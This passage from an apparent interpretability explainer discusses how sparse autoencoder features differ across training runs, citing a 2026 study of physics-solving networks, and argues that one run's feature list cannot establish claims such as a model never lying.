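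*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physical equations. Features from different autoencoder runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects was stable across networks trained from different starting points.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to remove a classifier's reliance on gender can test directly whether a set of features lets them do that, and it doesn't matter if another set works equally well. But some researchers hope to list every feature in a model to establish, for example, that it will never lie. A list from one run cannot support such a claim, because other runs find interpretable features that are missing from that list.
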